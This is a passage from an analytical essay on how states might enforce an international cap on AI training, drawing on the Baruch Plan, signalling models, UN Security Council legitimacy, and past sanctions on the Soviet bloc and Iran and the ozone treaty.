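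*P* counts only the harm that T would escape by yielding. If T thinks A will keep the chip embargo whatever happens, yielding spares it nothing. If T sees a 50% chance that A would lift the sanctions, yielding spares it 6 on average, which is less than 8, so T refuses even though A has accepted the cap. Iraq's experience would encourage such suspicion. In April 1991, after the coalition had freed Kuwait, the Security Council extended the sanctions until Iraq met further demands about its weapons, its border and reparations. An unstated wish to see Saddam Hussein gone lay behind these demands.

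The target may also doubt that the sanctions will last. Drezner finds that an ad hoc coalition does worse than a single state acting alone, because the target prefers to wait for the coalition to collapse. Sanctions mandated by an international organisation don't have this weakness.

The inequality leaves out T's reputation. A may obey every limit it imposes on T and still conclude that T is easy to push around.

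### Why A's promise may not be enough

A could promise not to exploit T's restraint. In most disputes such a promise is somewhat credible, because a government that breaks it suffers later. Suppose that cheating on a trade deal would gain A 10 at once but lose it 3 a year in cooperation. After four years A would be worse off than if it had kept its word, so T has some reason to trust A if A cares about the next decade.

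But if cheating gives A a lasting lead in AI, T won't be able to retaliate in the first year or any later one, so A never loses the 3 a year. T can work this out before it stops training, so it has little reason to believe the promise.

It doesn't help much if A's leaders mean what they say, since T would also have to trust every later government that inherited the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China has this weakness, since China would have to start relying on America's promise of non-interference at the moment it lost the means to punish a breach. (If the leader's advantage would fade within a few years, the promise is about as good as any other between rivals.)

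### The Baruch Plan

American officials faced a similar problem in 1946, from the enforcer's side. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had used two on Japan the previous August. Many people inside and outside government expected any future major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines attempts in those years to put atomic energy under international authority and looks for lessons for AI.

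In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who headed wartime scientific research, proposed a plan in stages. States would first share basic science, then accept inspections and exchange more sensitive knowledge, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, set out a much more detailed plan in March 1946. Its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough and wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement broke down. Once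 the authority existed, the United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases. According to a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement, rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for the committee, and he made the plan much tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) writes for the Carnegie Endowment. Under Baruch's version, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give up their weapons only at a later stage.

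Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every state would renounce atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have had to disarm at once and hope that the Soviet Union kept its word.

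The Soviets objected that Baruch's plan preserved the American monopoly while restricting everyone else. Zaidi and Dafoe take this objection seriously, describing the opening survey as a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made a similar argument at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

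Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this a waste of effort, because the other great powers could go to war with one that broke the treaty, regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

In the inequality, *F* would have been very large for the Soviet Union throughout the early stages, because the Americans would still have had their bombs, factories and bombers, and would have learned where Soviet uranium came from. Their promise to disarm later could have reduced *F* only if Stalin believed it.

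In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Atomic arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Sincere fear and American advantage

Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal plan believed it could work. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had once wanted political reforms from the Soviet Union in exchange for cooperation on the bomb. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition, partly because he was more worried about the bomb itself.

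Other supporters were calculating. Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told Congress that America needed either an enforceable ban or "exclusive supremacy". He usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, though Bush and his colleague James Conant had told Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan went as far as American security allowed. If the talks failed, they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, and they preferred that to conceding more. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

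Stalin therefore faced a proposal that some supporters sincerely meant to avert a catastrophe, but that would also have given the United States an advantage for years. Proof of their sincerity would not have removed that advantage, and it might not have reassured him for long, because American opinion was shifting quickly. In 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

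One failure doesn't prove that the order of the stages was decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. The two powers were at odds in several parts of the world, and news of Soviet atomic spies had turned American opinion against cooperation. Soviet leaders also saw foreign inspectors as a danger in themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without looking like an existential threat to the Soviet Union. For that reason alone, Stalin might have rejected even a plan under which the Americans disarmed on the first day.

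They also list ways in which AI differs from atomic energy, most of which would make it harder to get T to yield. The commercial value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s, while AI is already a major industry, so *G* is larger. A nuclear power gains little from more weapons once it can retaliate after a surprise attack, but AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau, so *F* could keep growing. AI work is harder to detect from outside than bomb tests and missile sites, which lowers *v*. Everyone in 1946 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but AI may not cause a disaster that visible before governments have to negotiate.

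However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been in 1946. They wrote this before the United States imposed sweeping chip controls in 2022.

### Targets that would resist anyway

A can reduce *F* by accepting its own cap, but it can't change *G*. If T thinks talk of catastrophe is nonsense and is counting on AI to revive its economy, it might value the model at 15 instead of 5. *G* + *F* would then be 18 even with A under the same cap, and T would refuse B's demands as firmly as A's.

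T yields to much smaller penalties if it comes to share the fear. Suppose T thinks its own training run has a 6% chance of causing a disaster that would mean a loss of 100 for T. The model's value to T then drops from 5 to −1. If A has accepted the cap, any penalty above 2 is now enough. Even if A hasn't, *G* + *F* is only 11, so T just barely yields to sanctions worth 12.

T may also expect to win. It then loses its own chance of coming out on top under a cap that binds everyone, a loss the inequality has so far left out. If T gives itself a 30% chance of a prize worth 40, it loses a further 12 by stopping. That brings the total to 20 even when A is under the cap, so T refuses. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up, as Chris McGuire suggests, they might resist a universal cap for this reason, however well they thought of the people proposing it.

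T also has an incentive to call enforcement a bid for dominance whether or not it believes this, because it loses nothing by making the accusation and may win C's sympathy. If T privately puts *F* at 3, it may still get better terms by acting as though *F* were 12. Chinese complaints about American chip controls are therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to limits that also applied to the United States.

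T's behaviour would be more informative. If A accepted the cap, let T's inspectors in, and offered to lift the sanctions on a fixed date, and T still refused, fear of A's lead probably wouldn't be T's main reason. Neither side made such an offer in 1946. Baruch never proposed that the United States give up its bombs at the outset, and Gromyko's plan would have let Moscow veto any international penalty.

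## How do third states judge an enforcer's motive?

C, the maker of memory chips, can't rely on what A and T say about A's motive, so it has to judge A mainly by what A does, especially by what A is willing to give up.

### Limits that an ambitious state would refuse

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when this kind of evidence should be convincing. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains his model and tests it in a laboratory. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. A hostile state scores 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects while the other cooperates. Either kind scores 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates while the other defects. Neither state knows which kind the other is, and the stakes of the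 first meeting can be lower or higher than those of the second.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign. Suppose also that a state which cooperates at the first meeting will pass for benign, and one that defects will pass for hostile. Yoder and Haynes's payoffs then give these average scores over the two meetings:

| Stakes of the first meeting, as a share of the second | Benign state cooperates first | Benign state defects first | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state defects first |
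|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

When the stakes are low, the hostile state cooperates too, because a small sacrifice now lets it cheat a trusting partner later. When the stakes are high, even the benign state is too afraid to cooperate. The two kinds of state behave differently only in the middle row, so that is the only case where cooperation shows which kind a state is. Kydd proved that a middle range like this always exists, although it is lower when there is less trust. With these payoffs, it runs from 40% to 67% when trust is 20%, and from 20% to 25% when trust is 10%.

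Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, doubt that governments can find this range in practice. Yoder and Haynes gave people in a laboratory the same incentives. Middling stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in his model. Players remained quite unsure of each other even after the most credible signals, and benign pairs often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation considerably harder, though in theory a small enough first step should have overcome it. The players weren't governments, but the result suggests that a government which starts out distrusting A may need more than one well-chosen concession.

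In the AI case, a cap that exempts A's military laboratories would barely restrict A, so even a state that wanted to dominate everyone could accept one. A could instead dismantle all its AI data centres, but even a well-meaning A would refuse to do that while T might be hostile. A middle option is for A to offer to obey the same cap as T and admit foreign inspectors. Under those terms, a state that hoped to pull ahead while T obeyed would lose most of what it wanted. An enforcer invites doubt about its motive if it sells the target some of the goods it calls dangerous, as the United States has done with AI chips.

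If A offers a mutual cap, C learns that A probably isn't seeking dominance for itself. C doesn't learn which of the two fears A has, since a state that feared only T's dominance might also accept a mutual cap. To find out, C would have to watch how A acts when the two fears call for different responses, such as when one of A's allies breaches the agreement. C may not need to know, because its safety depends more on whether A seeks dominance than on which fear motivates A.

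### Asking a neutral body

A superpower can usually coerce a weaker state without anyone's help, yet it often lets an international organisation slow it down. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) that it does so because bystanders can respond to coercion by refusing to cooperate on other matters. After the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan in 1998, a White House official told him that it had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". Going through an organisation reduces this loss of cooperation by giving two groups of bystanders information they lack.

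Foreign leaders usually understand the policy but don't know how far the coercer means to go. If A takes its case to an independent body, it gives up some options, has to bargain with the members, loses time and accepts closer scrutiny of what it does next. An aggressive state would be less willing to accept this, so A's willingness is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, aimed at C rather than T.

Foreign publics know much less about the policy and have little reason to study it, so they look for a shortcut, such as a verdict from someone they trust. Thompson draws on research on the US Congress, which found that a committee is most informative to the full chamber when its members have diverse views and are representative of that chamber. He thinks the UN Security Council comes closest to this in matters of war. Its fifteen members come from every region, a resolution needs nine votes, and any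 of the five permanent members can veto it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people in C think there is a 50% chance that A's sanction against T is justified. A's close friends would endorse 95% of justified sanctions and 90% of unjustified ones, so their endorsement should raise that estimate only to about 51%. Endorsement by a more diverse body that endorses 80% of justified sanctions and 20% of unjustified ones should raise it to 80%. But A takes a bigger risk by asking the diverse body, which turns down one justified sanction in five. Ad hoc coalitions have the opposite problem. They consist of states that already agree with the coercer, so outsiders learn little from their support.

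C could be reassured in either of these ways without believing that A has any right to punish T. It might conclude only that A's aims are limited and that the sanction won't hurt C. In that case, C's support would not be evidence that it considers the sanction legitimate.

### Iraq in 1990–91

Thompson's main case is the American response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Many governments worried about American aims as well as Iraqi ones. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia suspected that the United States wanted permanent bases, and France's defence minister warned of American "hegemonic temptations". A Soviet official complained that there was no guarantee American troops would leave Saudi Arabia after the crisis.

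The administration of George H. W. Bush went to the Security Council at every stage, and accepted delays and tighter limits on force as a result. The Council imposed a trade embargo on 6 August, and American and British warships were ready to enforce it. But they let ships through for weeks, mainly because the Soviet Union had not agreed to the use of force. The resolution that allowed force, on 25 August, limited the navies to measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances", a tighter wording than the Americans wanted. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had warned that going back to the Council would restrict what they could do.

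Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November collecting votes for a resolution authorising war. The Soviet Union wanted to give Iraq until 31 January to withdraw, the United States wanted an earlier date, and they settled on a French compromise of 15 January. Bush worried that the delay would lead to more American deaths, since Iraqi troops were using it to dig in.

By November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain would support an attack only with the Council's approval. Nearly forty countries eventually sent personnel, and foreign governments gave the United States $54 billion towards the cost. The day after the war began, Egypt's foreign minister said he was confident that its purpose was to free Kuwait and not to destroy Iraq.

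The Americans stopped once they had freed Kuwait, although polls before the war showed that the American public wanted Saddam Hussein gone. George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the UN resolutions allowed. He had other reasons, including the burden of an occupation, and leaders tend to make their motives look better in memoirs. But his son and Colin Powell also said that the resolutions had constrained him.

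UN approval also helped leaders at home. François Mitterrand, the French president, thought the UN Charter's article on self-defence already made the war legal, but he told Baker this wouldn't persuade voters because "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers." Egypt and Turkey also urged Baker to get resolutions that would protect them from domestic opponents.

### Iraq in 2003

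In 2003 George W. Bush's administration also sought the Council's approval, failed to get it, and invaded Iraq with a "coalition of the willing". Governments in the region feared that the invasion was the first step in a larger plan, and the United States later struggled to find help with peacekeeping and reconstruction. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a resolution "gives us something to work with domestically". The diplomat was confident that with a resolution Turkey could have offered more active support, such as a base for American ground troops.

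The attempt to win approval did little to reassure anyone. A state that will go ahead whatever the answer accepts some delay and diplomatic work but gives up little freedom of action. So if an enforcer submits its case against a target to a neutral body, a third state should consider what the enforcer would do if the body refused.

European public support was much lower for the Iraq War than for the Gulf War. In October 1990, roughly 70% of Western Europeans supported intervention. In January 2003, EOS Gallup Europe found that only 19% of Europeans did. It also asked people in thirty countries whether the United States should intervene without UN approval, and Slovakia was the only country where more people said yes than no. When it asked whether their own country should take part if the Security Council approved, more people said yes than no in fifteen countries.

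The comparison between the wars is weaker than it looks. In 1990 Iraq had just conquered a neighbour, while in 2003 the United States attacked because of weapons it said Iraq had. Many people would have preferred the first war even without a Security Council. The Council's members may also have approved the first war because it was more popular. Thompson replies that most eventual supporters were deeply torn at first. This shows that their support wasn't certain from the start, but it doesn't show how much of it came from the vote.

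Questions about a single war avoid part of this problem. In January 2003 Gallup International found majorities for joining the war in only two of 39 countries, the United States and Australia. According to Thompson, the prospect of UN authorisation raised support by 30 to 50% in most EU countries, 46% in Canada, 56% in Australia and 29% in India. But respondents were guessing how they would feel about a vote that had not happened. They may also have assumed that the Security Council would approve only if someone found better evidence of Iraqi weapons. That would fit Thompson's theory that people treat approval as a sign that the case is sound, but a poll can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the imagined evidence.

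A survey experiment could test whether the Council's approval changes how people view a sanction. Researchers would describe the same dispute and evidence to everyone, tell a random half that the Council had approved the sanction, and compare the two groups' answers. For a case like T's, they would have to run the experiment in countries like C and ask about economic sanctions. Thompson studied only military force, though he expects his argument to apply to economic coercion too.

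Thompson also argues that publics responded to information and not to a belief in the Council's right to decide. In 325 pages of Council debates about coercing Iraq, he found only one speech that approvingly called the Council or its resolutions legitimate. But the same speakers kept invoking the "will" of the international community, which sounds much like a claim to authority. Thompson also notes that 75% of French people approved of using force in October 1990, while only 42% approved of French participation in early November. He thinks people who felt a moral duty would have wanted to join in. But people can think a war is rightful and still not want their own children to fight in it. Thompson acknowledges that publics probably responded to both information and norms.

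### Approval as a bargain

Since the Gulf War, states have behaved as if using force without the UN Security Council's approval would harm them. Voeten finds this puzzling if the Council's legitimacy comes from law or morality. *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (Voeten 2005) argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about where a use of force might lead, rather than for an impartial judgement of the case. In this account, the major powers bargain over what the strongest state may do, and approval means that it has stayed within limits they accept.

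If the strongest state acts without the Council's approval, the others know that it has crossed an agreed line, and each knows that the rest know it too. Suppose ten states would like to resist it, but resistance works only if at least six take part. Without an agreed line, each may hold back because it isn't sure that five others will join. A refusal by the Council gives all ten the same cue.

The Gulf War fits both accounts, since the Council was diverse and its major powers had also struck a bargain. Telling the accounts apart would require cases with a neutral judgement but no great-power bargain, or the reverse. For example, a panel of respected scientists from small neutral countries might examine T's data centre and confirm the breach. The finding should raise public support for sanctions considerably on Thompson's account, but do little on Voeten's, because the panel can't restrain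 A or bargain on behalf of those who could.

An experiment could also test whether people treat Security Council approval as a judgement of the case or as a bargain that limits the strongest state. It could tell only some respondents that members had sold their votes, using the concessions and side-payments that US Secretary of State James Baker offered in November 1990. Respondents who treat approval as a judgement should give it less weight after learning of the payments. Those who treat it as a bargain should value it as much as before, provided that the limits on the strongest state held.

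The two accounts also differ about predictable vetoes. If T's closest ally vetoes a sanction that it would have vetoed whatever the evidence, outsiders learn almost nothing from the veto about whether T breached the agreement, so on Thompson's account A should lose little support for acting anyway. On Voeten's account, A still has no agreement with the other powers, and acting without one should alarm them.

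Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, note that the Security Council's most important negotiations take place in secret. They accept that it may need secrecy, since the great powers might otherwise play to outside audiences and never agree. This seems to favour Voeten, because secrecy suits a bargain better than it suits the scrutiny that Thompson thinks makes a coercer's signals credible. Lawyers may object to both accounts. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that when the Council or its permanent members flout the law, they may undermine the Council's authority. In that case, a bargain that ignores the rules would not be enough.

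None of this would help much in a dispute between the United States and China over AI. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block sanctions against itself. C would have to judge the enforcer's motive without the Council approval that mattered so much in 1990.

### Does a bad motive make a justified sanction illegitimate?

Suppose C becomes fairly sure that A mainly wants to hold T back. T did break the cap, and the treaty provides for this sanction. Has A lost the right to impose it?

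There is a good case that A's motive doesn't make its embargo illegitimate. A and B impose the same embargo, with the same effect on T and the same protection for everyone else, so it would be odd if B's half were rightful and A's half wrongful. Governments also seldom have a single motive, because ministers who vote for the same sanction may each have a different reason. And if a bad motive were enough to invalidate a sanction, almost any violator could escape by pointing out that its enforcer was ambitious, as great powers usually are. On this view, A's motive affects only how we should judge its leaders, and the sanction is legitimate if T broke a rule it had accepted and the penalty is proportionate to the danger.

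But enforcing a rule involves many decisions, and a motive can influence all of them. If a prosecutor charges only political opponents, they have a serious complaint even if every one of them is guilty. Similarly, if ten states exceed the cap and A punishes only the three it regards as rivals, including T, then T can't claim to be innocent, but it can fairly say that A isn't really enforcing the cap.

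A's motive may also lead it to punish too much. If A wants to keep T down, it has a reason to treat an ambiguous inspection report as proof, to choose the harsher of two penalties, and to add new conditions once T has met the old ones. Most of this won't have happened yet when C decides whether to join, so C can't check for it, and what C believes about A's motive may be its best guide.

On this argument, motive matters because it helps to predict conduct. It would matter much less if A couldn't act on it, for example because someone else decided which breaches to punish and when to lift sanctions. A bad motive therefore doesn't make a well-founded sanction illegitimate, but it weakens A's claim to make those decisions itself.

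Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions supports this view. It tests whether an institution's legitimacy is justified, not whether others perceive it as legitimate. An institution's claim to the right to rule is stronger the better it meets three criteria. It must not persist in serious injustices that violate basic human rights, its conduct must not depart grossly from its declared goals and procedures, and it must provide benefits that states couldn't get without it. It should also supply reliable information that helps states coordinate, be transparent enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals.

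None of these criteria requires members to have good motives, but selective enforcement would count against an institution under the second. If a council set up to keep the world safe from runaway AI punished only one power's rivals, there would be a gross disparity between its goals and its conduct. C could observe this after a few years without learning anyone's motives.

By this standard the Security Council does rather badly on transparency and accountability, and Buchanan and Keohane see no compelling moral justification for the veto. They still judge the Council legitimate, largely because they think its benefits for security and human rights are real. But they don't think only the Council can authorise force. They think other bodies might sometimes authorise it when the Council fails to act, although they are sceptical of leaving the decision to a coalition of democracies. Thompson's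 theory suggests a further reason for scepticism in T's case, since a coalition of like-minded states would have trouble convincing anyone outside it.

A sanction against T would also be preventive, because T's model hasn't harmed anybody yet. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, ask when states may attack to avert a harm that isn't imminent. They argue that such an attack can be justified only under rules that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified intervention without making it too hard to act. Their scheme would hold states accountable before and after they use force, and would also hold states accountable for opposing preventive action. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputes their claim that preventive force can sometimes be justified. Cutting off chips does far less harm than a war, so a sanction should need less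 justification, but the enforcer can misjudge the danger just as an attacker can.

Accountability of this kind could also reveal something about A. Suppose A had to state in advance what inspectors would find in T's data centre, and to compensate T if they didn't find it. If A believed its own accusation, it would expect to pay nothing. If it were using the accusation as a pretext, it would expect to pay often, so its willingness to accept the rule would be a costly signal. (A could still have a selfish motive for making a true accusation, and the rule wouldn't reveal that.)

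In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane look favourably on an arrangement in which the target chooses its enforcers. A fragile democracy, for example, could agree in advance that certain states may intervene without the Security Council's approval if someone tries to overthrow its government by force. An AI treaty could likewise have each member name the states that may punish it, and for which breaches. If T had named A, it could hardly object to A's motives later. But T would more likely have named C instead, because C's motives worry it less.

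## Which past enforcement coalitions were broad, and why?

If third states care mainly about an enforcer's motive, they should have joined past coalitions more readily when the danger was common to all than when the enforcer stood to gain on a rival. Four cases offer a partial test: Western limits on trade with the Soviet bloc, sanctions on Iran, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and sanctions on Russia since 2022. None concerned AI, and the enforcers usually had several motives at once, so the most useful comparisons are between episodes in which the target stayed the same and something else changed.

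### The Soviet bloc and the Siberian pipeline

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. In the early 1980s, its members were Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*. They kept common lists of forbidden goods, and each member could veto a change. The danger was the Soviet army, which threatened most of them directly.

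According to the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, US allies consistently resisted limiting exports to the Soviet Union for any purpose except strategic security. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the only export control they agreed on was to stop granting exceptions to the CoCom lists, and even that had escape clauses. When the United States stopped its firms from selling Moscow steel mills and aluminium smelters, French and German firms sold them instead. Some companies also broke the rules their governments had accepted. In the early 1980s, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

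The Reagan administration tried to go further after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. According to Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, the administration gave European governments about five hours' notice before suspending export licences for high technology, including oil and gas equipment, on 29 December. The Soviet Union needed American-designed turbines and compressors for a new pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. By one estimate, the pipeline would have more than doubled European imports of Soviet gas by 1988, and some American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use this dependence to pressure their allies (Nephew (2019), in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*).

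Washington said it was punishing the Soviet Union for the repression in Poland. But nobody had proof that Moscow had ordered it, and important American officials had wanted to stop the pipeline long before the crackdown, so some Europeans concluded that Poland was an excuse.

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) reports that he also extended it to foreign companies that used American patents and licences. American farmers kept selling grain to Moscow, because Reagan had promised during his campaign to end an earlier grain embargo. Europeans also remembered what had happened to Komatsu, a Japanese maker of pipelaying machines. In 1981 Japan's prime minister had agreed, at Reagan's request, that Komatsu would not complete a sale to the Soviet Union. Ten days later the US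 Commerce Department licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to make the same export.

European companies began to comply. Then Margaret Thatcher criticised the American rules in the House of Commons, and one government after another ordered its firms to ignore them. The European Community (1982) called on Washington to withdraw the rules. France threatened to requisition the French branch of Dresser, an American company, and fill the Soviet order itself. Washington banned the disobedient firms from American trade, which hurt American companies too, and members of Congress began to draft bills to reverse the sanctions. Reagan dropped the sanctions on 13 November. European firms signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviet Union in the next six months.

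The allies feared the same Soviet army throughout, and CoCom lasted until 1994. They rebelled when the United States set the terms alone, applied its law to their companies and left most of the cost to them. Any of these could explain the revolt without reference to motive. But the grain sales did affect how Europeans saw the American motive. Nephew finds that the refusal to accept similar losses made Washington look self-serving. The suspicion lasted at least until 1984, when West Germany's economics minister warned that Bonn would not tolerate any further tightening of controls on trade with the East (news report, *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*, 1984).

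### Iran, with and without the Security Council

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed four sanctions resolutions against Iran, which many governments suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. Russia and China voted for all four. They also used their veto power as leverage to keep the measures narrow, so the resolutions restricted arms and nuclear and missile technology but not the oil trade.

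The heaviest pressure came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. The United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for the oil, but exempted countries that sharply cut their purchases. Japan, South Korea, India and others bought less. Some of these governments probably feared an Iranian bomb, but they had to comply either way. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from the sanctions.

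Donald Trump took the United States out of that deal in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, as Prothom Alo's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose Iran nuclear sanctions* recounts. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran to be within its limits, so there was no agreed breach to punish. The European governments opposed the move, and the EU updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions and lets them sue for their losses. Britain, France and Germany created INSTEX, a company meant to settle trade with Iran without dollars, but it didn't complete a transaction until 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Total, the French oil company, and Maersk, the Danish shipping line, pulled out of Iran anyway.

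European governments told their firms to defy Washington in both 1982 and 2018, but the firms did so only in 1982. The 1982 dispute affected a few manufacturers with signed contracts, and France was ready to take over a factory. The 2018 dispute affected every large company that needed dollars. Suppose a firm earns 100 in the United States and 2 in Iran. A 5% chance of losing its American business costs it 5 on average, more than the 2 it earns in Iran, so it leaves Iran whatever its government thinks of American motives. Nephew quotes Drezner's remark that chief executives care about profits, not relative gains or political reputation.

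The firms gave in and left, although their governments wanted them to stay. Some buyers kept purchasing Iranian oil, particularly small Chinese refineries that got it at a discount. Iran gradually abandoned the limits on its nuclear program.

In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to restore the old UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 deal known as snapback. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, mostly because they thought a country that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures.

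Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used snapback successfully in 2025. According to UN News (2025), a participant starts the process by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically, so a permanent member can use its veto to end the relief but not to block the sanctions.

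According to the United Nations, the resolution received four votes on 19 September 2025, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, while nine members voted against it and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, a proposal backed by Russia and China to delay the sanctions for six months failed by the same margin (Massoud 2025, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). The three European governments said they had offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. In their view, Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

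The sanctions returned at the end of that week. According to the United Nations, supporters told the Council that all member states had to comply. In response, Iran moved to suspend a recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on inspections. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared the return of sanctions invalid. Three governments had therefore created a legal duty for every UN member that two of the powers best able to help Iran said did not exist.

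The Council rejected snapback when the United States asked for it and accepted it when the Europeans did, which suggests that the enforcer's standing matters. But by the time the Europeans asked in 2025, Iran had far more highly enriched uranium, and the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites that June. Some members may have responded differently because their view of Iran had changed, not because of who was asking.

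### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, whichever country released the chemicals. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the catastrophe belief. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Protocol.

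Countries had reasons besides fear to join the Montreal Protocol. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, says that any such agreement has to give outsiders an incentive to join and stop them from free-riding. The Protocol's members addressed both problems by restricting trade with outsiders in the controlled chemicals. They also agreed to list, within three years, products containing these chemicals. Members that did not object to the list would ban imports of those products from non-members a year later.

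The treaty allowed an exception for a country that stayed outside but obeyed the same limits and submitted data to prove it. This exception remains in the text published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did, not on whether it was a friend or rival. An enforcer like B, which fears a disaster from any source, would also want penalties to depend on what a country does.

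Duncan Brack, who studied the trade rules, found that the negotiators later disagreed about what the rules were for. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to take part. Others thought it was to stop factories from moving to countries without limits, with wide participation as a side effect. A government that fears losing its factories to other countries is concerned with relative gains, even if the treaty is meant to prevent skin cancer. European producers also suspected that American chemical companies favoured limits because they had secretly developed substitutes to sell. The treaty still went ahead, perhaps because it bound American producers too.

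Industry could replace CFCs in most uses at a moderate cost, and the big producers could make money from the replacements. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. They argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should help pay for the change, and China and India joined only after the parties set up the Multilateral Fund for this in 1990. Since the bargain depended on payments, rich countries could break it too. Duval asks whether a country that fails to pay its contribution is in breach of the treaty, and how developing countries could force it to pay.

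The trade limits alone could have been enough to make a country like C join. In the earlier free-riding example, C stayed out of a coalition because joining would have left it 0.5 worse off and its help would have improved its own safety by only 0.06. If the members had also cut C off from trade worth 1 for staying out, C would have joined even with no fear of a catastrophe. Universal membership therefore does not show that every member feared one.

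Universal membership did not prevent cheating either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, were rising even though production should have ended. Investigators traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the episode led the treaty's bodies to identify a range of weaknesses in its institutions (EIA (2025)).

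### Russia after 2022

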